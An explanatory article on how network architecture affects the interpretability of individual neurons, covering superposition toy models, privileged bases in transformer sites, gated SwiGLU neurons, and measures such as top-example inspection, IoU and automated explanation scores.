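# How network architecture affects whether individual neurons are interpretable

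## What neurons, features and polysemanticity are

An artificial neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers, using numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. People who want to know how a trained network works often start with its neurons, the smallest parts whose activity they can watch. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but many respond to several unrelated things. The proportion of each kind depends partly on the network's architecture, the design that engineers fix before training, such as how wide the layers are or which function each neuron applies.

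### Layers and neurons

A layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list. For each number in the new list, it forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one position in the new list, and its activation is the number at that position after the activation function is applied.

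Suppose a layer receives two numbers, the brightness of the left and right halves of a small image patch. Neuron A computes ReLU(left − right) and neuron B computes ReLU(right − left). If the left half has brightness 3 and the right half 1, then A is 2 and B is ReLU(−2), which is 0. If the halves are swapped, only B fires. So A can be described simply as detecting edges that are brighter on the left, and B as detecting edges that are brighter on the right. Without the ReLU, B would always equal −A and would add no information.

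Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, the residual stream, which its layers read from and add to. Some layers move information between tokens, while the others, the MLP layers, work on one token at a time. An MLP layer expands the token's vector to a larger number of hidden units, applies the activation function to each and projects the result back down. These hidden units are the transformer's neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer, which is about the simplest case there is.

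### Features, and neurons that carry one or several

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "text in German" or "a curve at this angle". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three more precise definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and each has a problem. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding network has learned that chemists haven't. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but they admit that this is slightly circular. A count of neurons that represent only one feature therefore depends on what the person counting accepts as one feature.

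A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give the example of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each of these neurons fires for curves in one orientation with a radius of roughly 60 pixels, and as a curve rotates, one detector stops firing and the next starts. The team also used their understanding of the mechanism to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They still could not rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus.

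A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite this neuron, they got cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. One of the 512 neurons in a small transformer studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

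Polysemantic neurons make it harder to trace how a network computes. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can examine them separately. These neurons are also common. Chan claims in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in image or text models beyond toy size has found some, and cites a study of a small language model whose neurons fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

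Some apparent polysemanticity may come from gaps in the observer's knowledge. A commenter on Chan's post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher labels it polysemantic.

Features might align with individual neurons because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, which sets those units' coordinates apart from every other direction in activation space. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. It encourages features to align with single neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since one could rotate its coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes.

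### The superposition hypothesis

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than a layer has neurons by giving each feature its own direction (a particular mixture of neurons) and letting the directions overlap. A space of *m* dimensions can have only *m* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *m*. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like a faint presence of the others.

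To see whether training ever finds such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to understand completely. Its input *x* is a list of *n* artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so that a high *S* means rare features. The network squeezes the list into *m* hidden dimensions, fewer than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

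*h* = *Wx*, and *x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

Column *Wᵢ* of the matrix *W* is the direction of feature *i*. Training minimises the squared error between *x* and *x′*, weighting each feature's error by its importance *Iᵢ*.

A model can represent three equally important features in two hidden dimensions by setting their directions 120 degrees apart: *W₁* = (1, 0), *W₂* = (−½, √3/2), *W₃* = (−½, −√3/2). Any two of them have a dot product of −½. If the biases are zero and only feature 1 is active, with the value 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The two −½ values are interference, and because they are negative, the ReLU sets them to zero. The output is then 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly the input.

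The arrangement fails when more than one feature is active at once. If features 1 and 2 are both 1, the output is (½, ½, 0), which has the right features at half strength and a squared error of ½. If all three are 1, their directions cancel, so the hidden vector is zero and the squared error is 3.

Whether it helps for features to share a dimension therefore depends on how often they are active at the same time. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the others, and always has the value 1 when active (a simplification of the original set-up). With three features and two dimensions, one option is to give two features a dimension each and always output the average value for the third. Another is to put two features at opposite ends of one axis and give the third its own axis.

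| Arrangement | Expected squared error | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three directions at 120° | 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³ | 0.56 | 0.004 |
| Two features kept, one dropped | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| One opposite pair, one separate | 2*p*² | 0.50 | 0.005 |

The three formulas give the same error at *p* = 1/3. Above that it is better to drop a feature, and below it the triangle is best. At *p* = 0.05, the triangle's error is about a twelfth of the error from dropping a feature. The triangle does better when features are rare because they very seldom occur together, and interference adds error only when they do, whereas a dropped feature adds error every time it occurs. The exponents in the formulas reflect this difference.

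The same trade-off governs larger cases. When features are very rare, inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss, and for an active value of 1 Elhage and colleagues write their contribution as

Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(1 − ReLU(‖*Wᵢ*‖² + *bᵢ*))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *Iⱼ* ReLU(*Wⱼ*·*Wᵢ* + *bⱼ*)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the interference, which is zero wherever the dot product is negative, or slightly positive with a negative bias to cancel it. In a linear network, which has no ReLU, overlap of either sign adds to the loss, so storing more features than dimensions never helps. Trained networks with twenty features and five dimensions fit this analysis. The linear version kept only the five most important features. The ReLU version did the same when features were always present, but stored more features as they became rarer, beginning with the less important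 ones.

How well a feature can be recovered depends on the readout. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Three directions cannot each have their own axis when there are only two axes. In the triangle above, the first hidden coordinate is *x₁* − ½*x₂* − ½*x₃* and the second is proportional to *x₂* − *x₃*, so both respond to more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes the general pigeonhole argument that when there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

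The hidden coordinates of this first model aren't strictly neurons, since no activation function acts on them. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons, keeping the best of a thousand runs at each setting. When each feature was present at least half of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When features were present between about 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons were monosemantic and the other two shared three features. When features were present 8% of the time or less, all five neurons were polysemantic. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a weakness of this set-up is that copying a list doesn't require a hidden ReLU, so training tends to produce networks that work around it.

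A harder task, computing the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons, does require a nonlinear hidden layer, and its neurons also shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic as features became rarer. At intermediate rarity the network had both kinds, and the neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and small weights for secondary features, so they look monosemantic if only their strongest activations are inspected.

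It is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The toy results predict more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and Elhage and colleagues note that InceptionV1 has more of them in its later layers, where features are more specialised and presumably rarer. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has the true list of features for a real network. Polysemantic neurons alone also don't show that a network uses superposition, since they can arise in other ways. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, say there is "ample evidence" that networks encode features in superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

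### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A network can represent fewer features than it has neurons and give each an orthogonal direction, yet still not align those directions with the neurons. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap of feature directions rather than the behaviour of neurons. Multiplication is an example of such misalignment. The product *xy* equals (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4, and a small ReLU network can approximate the two squares piece by piece. Some of its neurons then respond to *x* + *y* and look polysemantic to someone who varies *x* and *y* one at a time, even though the problem has only two quantities and the network has enough neurons. One could reply that *x* + *y* is the real feature here, so whether these neurons count as polysemantic depends on how "feature" is defined. Chan also trained small networks on tasks where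 one feature per neuron would have been a perfect solution. The networks didn't seem to learn that solution, even when they were wide enough to reach zero error.

A feature may also not correspond to a direction. If features are directions, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant should only make the same features stronger or weaker. Chan points to work on InceptionV1 in which such scaling changed the meaning of what later layers computed, and to a one-layer transformer that began to use non-linear representations when its activations were forced to be sparse. He doubts that non-linear representations account for most of what networks do, because linear methods have succeeded elsewhere.

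His remaining possibility is that a network computes without any meaningful features. A network can in principle memorise data somewhat like a lookup table, using ReLUs to extract individual bits from the binary form of an input or a weight. No neuron in such a network would have a sensible description. The known constructions often need weights too extreme for ordinary computer arithmetic, so training is unlikely to produce them exactly. But a similar dense code might suit a network that has to memorise a lot of patternless data.

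Chan acknowledges that he has not demonstrated any of this in a real model, and he thinks superposition probably does cause a substantial fraction of observed polysemanticity. Chance and training conditions may also contribute. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result by Lecomte and colleagues that sparse regularisation or noise can produce polysemantic neurons incidentally.

The finding that bears most directly on architecture comes from Bricken and colleagues, who tried to build language models without superposition, to the point of letting only one neuron fire at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They attribute this to cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token). Imagine one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features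 A, B, C and D, never present together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can give the correct token a probability of 1 when A occurs, but otherwise has to split the probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. A polysemantic neuron that fires for both A and B lets the network always split the probability between just two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, about 0.7, without any overlapping directions.

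Bricken and colleagues concluded that architecture alone cannot make a language model fully monosemantic, so they used a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a separate network, trained after the language model, that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction that need not match any neuron. For their 512 neurons, they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries.

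An architecture could fall well short of "fully" and still have many more readable neurons than the usual design. Someone choosing a network needs to know which design choices make it more likely that one neuron carries one feature, and how to tell whether those choices worked.

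## Which parts of a network have neurons that can be compared

Comparing two architectures by their neurons requires deciding which numbers inside each network count as neurons. A transformer produces many lists of numbers for every token, and in most of them the individual positions are arbitrary, because a second network could behave identically with the same information in different positions. We therefore learn little about an architecture by counting the monosemantic positions in such a list.

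### Why some coordinates are arbitrary

Suppose a network computes a hidden vector *h* = *W₁x* and then an output *y* = *W₂h*, with no activation function in between. Take any invertible matrix *M*, replace *W₁* with *MW₁* and replace *W₂* with *W₂M⁻¹*. The hidden vector is now *Mh*, but the output is

*W₂M⁻¹MW₁x* = *W₂W₁x*

which is what it was before. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, make this argument about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Nothing in the coordinates of an embedding hints at how to read it, so people have to look for meaningful directions instead, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

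Suppose the hidden vector is (1, 0) for German text and (0, 1) for French text, and the output is 2*h₁* + *h₂*, so German gives 2 and French gives 1. Rotating the hidden space by about 53 degrees, using the matrix *M* with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), changes the German vector to (0.6, 0.8) and the French vector to (−0.8, 0.6). Changing the output map to 0.4*h₁* + 2.2*h₂* keeps the outputs at 2 and 1. The network still computes exactly the same function, but neither coordinate is monosemantic any more.

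A ReLU between the two maps removes this freedom. The rotated vector for German has no negative entries, so it passes through unchanged. The vector for French becomes (0, 0.6), and the output is 1.32 instead of 1. A different output map could correct both values, but it would then give about 2.33 instead of 3 for a text in both languages. In general, the only ways to change a ReLU layer without affecting the network's output are to reorder its neurons, or to multiply a neuron's activation by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant. Neither change mixes neurons, so the number of monosemantic neurons stays the same.

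This shows that the coordinates are special, but not that training makes use of them. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested that with autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. Bird varied only the activation function. One version applied tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, to each coordinate. The other applied tanh to the length of the vector and left its direction alone:

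*f*(*x*) = tanh(‖*x*‖) · *x*/‖*x*‖

For the vector (3, 4), the coordinate-wise version gives roughly (1, 1) and the rotation-symmetric version gives (0.6, 0.8). The two agree exactly for vectors along an axis. Bird also removed every other source of preferred coordinates from the networks, and avoided classifiers because their outputs have one coordinate per class.

With the coordinate-wise function, the activations tended to gather in narrow clusters around the axes. With the rotation-symmetric one, they mostly formed smooth continua. Results from variants of Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs rather than removing them, were consistent with this pattern. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes an activation function whose preferred directions the experimenter can rotate, and according to Bird, the activations followed the rotation. However, these results all come from deliberately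 simple networks, and a cluster near an axis doesn't establish that a person can describe the corresponding neuron correctly.

If every activation function in a network is rotation-symmetric, the network has no individual neurons. For any rotation *R*, such a function satisfies *f*(*Rx*) = *Rf*(*x*), so rotating its input and then reversing the rotation on its output gives the same result as applying the function alone. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses this property to rewrite a layer so that each unit connects to exactly one unit in the next layer, without changing the output. The share of such a network's neurons that are monosemantic is undefined until someone chooses a basis.

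### The sites in a transformer

The same test applies to each place in a transformer where one might look for neurons.

| Site | What acts on it | Privileged basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | Addition and linear maps | No |
| Residual stream | Addition, normalisation and linear maps | Not by design |
| Queries, keys and values in attention | Dot products and linear maps | No |
| MLP hidden units | An activation function on each unit | Yes |
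| MLP outputs | Addition to the residual stream | Not by design |

Attention layers move information between tokens by comparing a query vector from one token with a key vector from another, using their dot product. Rotating all queries and keys in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged. The value vectors, which carry the information, pass through linear maps on both sides. Many current models also apply rotary position encodings to queries and keys. These encodings pair up the coordinates but don't single out either coordinate within a pair.

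MLP outputs are easier to misidentify, because "MLP activations" can mean either the hidden units or the layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, each MLP layer has 14,336 hidden units and projects them down to 4,096 outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of all the hidden units and corresponds to one coordinate of the residual stream. Choosing to analyse the hidden units or the outputs of an existing model also affects how many units a circuit needs.

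### Unexpected alignment in the residual stream

The table has "not by design" for the residual stream because trained transformers don't behave quite as the rotation argument suggests. Tim Dettmers had found that a few residual-stream coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why single coordinates hold such large values. A feature that points in a random direction spreads over all *d* coordinates, with about 1/√*d* of its length in each. Their model had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, so each coordinate would hold about 3% of such a feature's length. Yet in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test batch.

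The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. In a high-dimensional space, the entries of a random direction look like independent draws from a normal distribution, and so do the entries of a sum of random directions. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of one token's vector would therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. A vector with a single non-zero entry out of 1,280 would have a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The measured values were far above 3, and randomly rotating the same vectors lowered them to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis of 3 would not rule out features aligned with the coordinates, because features with normally distributed activations would give that value in any basis.

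One possible cause was LayerNorm, which normalises the input each layer takes from the residual stream. It subtracts the average over all coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it treats the coordinates slightly unequally. The team replaced it with a version that does neither. The new model performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

Another possible explanation was numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help a network. But when the team rotated a finished model, its loss changed by much less than it does between random seeds. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and both had a residual-stream kurtosis of almost exactly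 3. When every layer shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. When each read and write had its own rotation, only slight tails remained. The alignment therefore seems to build up when all the layers work in the same coordinates, and a transformer doesn't need it to perform well.

The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, a gradient of (1, 0) produces an update along (1, 0). If the matrix *M* from the example above rotates the gradient to (0.6, 0.8), Adam's update is along (1, 1), whereas ordinary gradient descent would follow (0.6, 0.8). Elhage and colleagues reached Adam by elimination and did not claim to have proved its role. A later experiment on a 12-million-parameter transformer gave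 more direct evidence. The kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 3 under gradient descent with momentum, which took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

If Adam's rescaling causes the outliers, Muon, a newer optimiser, should produce milder ones. Adam rescales every parameter separately, whereas Muon rescales along the singular directions of the gradient matrix, which rotate with the matrix (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis for Muon-optimised models on four benchmarks, but the differences are small and kurtosis was slightly higher on another benchmark, so this is weak support at best.

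None of these results makes the residual stream a good place to count readable neurons. High kurtosis means that some coordinates are unusual, but it doesn't identify a feature in any of them. The alignment also depends on the optimiser, so two architectures could differ there only because their developers trained them differently, and it is easy to remove. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream of trained language models to get rid of the outliers, which makes the models easier to store with 4-bit numbers and leaves their output unchanged.

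### Gated neurons and what "firing" means

The MLP hidden units are the better choice, but in most recent open models they are more complicated than the ReLU neurons described so far. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models all use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input. In the SwiGLU version, a neuron has a gate weight vector *w*_gate and an input weight vector *w*_in, and it computes

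*g* = *w*_gate · *x*, *u* = *w*_in · *x*, and *a* = Swish(*g*) × *u*

where Swish(*g*) = *g*/(1 + *e*⁻ᵍ). Swish is close to *g* for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones, with a shallow dip below zero in between. The activation *a* then scales the neuron's output weight vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Both the Swish and the multiplication act on each unit separately, so the hidden units still have a privileged basis.

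| Gate *g* | Input *u* | Activation *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −5 | 2 | −0.07 |

A ReLU neuron fires when its activation is above zero. A gated neuron can be strongly active in either direction, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) shows that the negative direction can be the meaningful one. For instance, one neuron in the language model OLMo-7B promotes "when" as the next token if its activation is negative, as it is after "puts you on multiple webpages at" (the original sentence continues with "as soon as"). Many of the neurons in the study reached much larger values in one direction than in the other, and the direction with larger values was often easier to interpret.

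The sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both the input weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's effect on the residual stream unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, but it turns every positive activation into a negative one. Someone who looks only at the highest positive activations could therefore give different interpretability scores to two networks that compute the same function.

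A neuron's positive and negative activations can also correspond to unrelated content. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that activates at about +2.8 on code with comparison operators and on text about positive and negative polarity, but goes down to −4.5 on phrases about time, such as "it wasn't until 1817". A list of its top positive examples would make it look like a clean negation neuron and omit its strongest responses.

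For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. When *g* is large, *a* is approximately *gu*. Like the product *xy* in the previous section, this grows with the square of *u* + *g* and shrinks with the square of *u* − *g*. Strong positive activations therefore correspond to the input direction *w*_in + *w*_gate, and strong negative ones to *w*_in − *w*_gate. Some polysemanticity remains after the split. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the strongest activations of the split neurons were about as interpretable as the features of a transcoder, a separately trained sparse approximation of the layer, but over a wider range of activations the neurons were noticeably less interpretable.

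A neuron with two input directions isn't necessarily polysemantic. Across 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and input weights of most neurons are nearly at right angles, but in their case studies both vectors often detected the same concept. For example, if the gate direction is (1, 0) and the input direction is (0, 1), a concept at (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with each. The neuron then fires positively only when both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. If the two vectors were identical, it would fire on half. This "double checking" may make detection more precise. The case studies cover only neurons in the last few layers that Gerstner and Schütze expected to be interpretable, so they don't show how common interpretable gated neurons are.

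Small negative values can matter too. When another OLMo-7B neuron has a weakly negative Swish value, it reinforces the word "again" in contexts where it normally suppresses it. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) similarly finds neurons that use negative values before the activation function to distinguish inputs that differ in syntax. Discarding everything below zero can therefore hide part of what a gated neuron does, although it is harmless for a ReLU neuron.

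### Choosing the site

The neurons to compare are the units that each pass individually through a nonlinear function, and their values are measured after that function. In a transformer, these are the hidden units of the MLP layers. If the layer is gated, the value to record is the product *a*, including its sign. In a convolutional image network, each channel after its ReLU is a neuron. When comparing ReLU neurons with gated ones, both the positive and negative values of the gated neurons need examining. Each MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 one-sided responses to describe, so any percentage should be labeled with the total it refers to.

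When a study measures the wrong part of the network, the length of the activation vector often shows it. If someone reports results for 4,096 "neurons" per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, those are coordinates of the residual stream or the MLP output, not the 14,336 hidden units. A more general check is to apply a random rotation to the activations and score the new coordinates in the same way, as researchers have done with image networks. If the rotated coordinates look just as interpretable as the original ones, the score gives no evidence that features line up with neurons. For gated layers, another useful check is whether the examples used to write each description include strong negative activations.

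## How to measure whether a neuron is interpretable

Researchers measure a neuron's interpretability indirectly, through narrower properties such as whether people see a pattern in the inputs that activate it most strongly, or whether a written description of the neuron predicts when it fires. A neuron can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens contains 20 tokens about music. A neuron's activation is 5.0 on each of those 20, 0.5 on each of 380 other tokens that have nothing in common, and zero on the rest. The share of its activity that concerns music depends on the measure used, since the music tokens make up 5% of the tokens that activate the neuron but about 34% of its total activation.

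| What one counts | Music | Everything else | Music's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest examples | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Firings | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| Summed activation | 100 | 190 | 34% |
| Summed squared activation | 500 | 95 | 84% |

Which of these shares to use depends on what the measurement is for. The neuron moves the residual stream ten times as far on a music token as on one of the others. 34% is a fair summary if the effect on the network's output grows in proportion to that movement, and 84% is a fair summary if the effect grows with the square of the movement. The 5% is the relevant figure for someone who needs the neuron to stay at zero whenever there is no music.

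### Inspecting the strongest examples

The usual first step is to run many inputs through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation, and read the top ten or twenty. If a reader finds a common theme, the score is the share of those examples that fit it. For the music neuron, all 20 of the top 20 examples fit.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this score is a form of recall. Let *A* be the set of inputs on which the neuron fires (here, fires strongly enough to make the list) and *C* the set of inputs that contain the concept. Then

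recall = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|, and precision = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

If we treat the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron fires, recall is the share of the neuron's firings that happen when the concept is present, and precision is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron fires. People who treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two names, so it helps to check which convention a study uses.

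A high score here shows what activates the neuron most, but it gives no information about weaker firings. It also can't reveal that a description is too broad, because "culture" would fit all 20 music tokens as well as "music" does. Elhage and colleagues judged neurons by their strongest examples in *Softmax Linear Units* but later came to doubt the measure.

### The interpretability illusion

The strongest examples also depend on which texts someone searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined a unit they call neuron 221 in BERT, an early transformer language model. The sentences that activated it most followed a different pattern in each source of text, and any one of these patterns would have supported a confident label. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences described events and began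 with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

The team then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held top sentences or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, 27 of 33 random directions in the same space, and only 4 of 29 random draws. Across four datasets, the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

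Part of the explanation is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, using only BERT's vector for it. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a theme, even if the direction as a whole doesn't correspond to that theme. Annotators also differed in how readily they found patterns, recording between 0.56 and 1.6 per set on average.

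These "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer computes for a whole sentence, not hidden units of an MLP layer. Nothing in the architecture distinguishes these coordinates from other directions, so it isn't surprising that random directions did just as well. The result therefore doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally misleading, but it does show why a study needs the random-rotation check described earlier.

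A reader who searches only one dataset can still misinterpret an MLP neuron. In a collection of contracts that never mention music, the music neuron's top 20 examples would all have an activation of 0.5, and a reader might well find a theme in them. Printing the activations beside the examples would help. It would not always have helped with BERT, where the ranges of the top ten activations from two datasets overlapped in 38% of comparisons. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

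### Choosing between two images

People can also show that they understand a unit by predicting how it responds, without describing it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw reference images that activate one channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%.

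People were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the channel. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of *p* means that they knew it in 2*p* − 1 of the trials, so they knew it in 84% and 64% of trials respectively. Lay participants did about as well as people familiar with such networks. People did not score significantly higher on channels hand-picked as interpretable than on random ones, which could mean that most channels are interpretable or that the task is too easy to reveal a difference.

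The task is probably easy, because Borowski and colleagues took both photographs from the extremes of the channel's range to get the best performance people could reach. A music neuron in an image network would score almost perfectly, since its weak activations would never be tested.

Polysemantic units can also score well on this task. If a channel fires equally for cats and cars, nine reference photographs will almost certainly include both, so the participant can pick the right image whichever one appears. With a single reference photograph, the reference and the correct image would show different things in half of the trials. The participant would have to guess in those trials, and the expected score would fall to 75%. A high score therefore shows that people can predict a unit's extreme responses from examples, but the unit may still have several meanings.

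### Overlap with labelled concepts

If a dataset already has labels for where each concept occurs, nobody needs to inspect the neuron's examples at all. Network Dissection, a method from 2017 for image networks, compares the region of an image where a channel is strongly active with the region that carries a label such as "dog". It scores the match by intersection over union:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *C*|

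The IoU is 1 only if the neuron fires on every instance of the concept and on nothing else. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

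Recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog", but IoU gives the right answer.

The weakness of IoU is that it depends on the threshold chosen for counting a neuron as firing. If only the top 0.2% of activations count, the music neuron fires on just the 20 music tokens, and its IoU with music is 1. If every activation above zero counts, it fires on 400 tokens, including those 20, and the IoU is 20/400, or 0.05. For a neuron that fires weakly on many tokens, an IoU reported without its threshold is therefore not very informative.

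The score also depends on the list of concepts. A neuron that responds to something nobody labelled will score badly even if it tracks it perfectly, while a longer list gives every neuron more chances of a match. If a dataset has equal numbers of cats and cars, a neuron that fires on all of them and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5 with "cat". A study with a threshold of 0.3, for example, would count it as a cat detector.

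### Scores for written explanations

Large language models have made it possible to describe neurons in bulk. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. The explaining model receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024) and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on.

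To score a description, a model reads it and predicts ("simulates") the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The explanation score is the correlation between the real activations *aᵢ* and the predicted ones *cᵢ*:

*r* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*cᵢ* − *c̄*) / (*σₐσ_c*)

where *ā* and *c̄* are averages and *σₐ* and *σ_c* are standard deviations. Suppose the description is "music" and the simulator predicts 1 for the 20 music tokens and 0 for all others. Over the whole text, the correlation is about 0.92. Its square, 0.84, is almost exactly music's share of the squared activation, because correlation gives large values so much weight. A description can therefore earn 0.92 while leaving 95% of the neuron's firings unexplained.

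In practice the score is even more lenient, because the examples aren't a random sample. For GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues used five passages with top activations and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong for one of the two years it covers, but this can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

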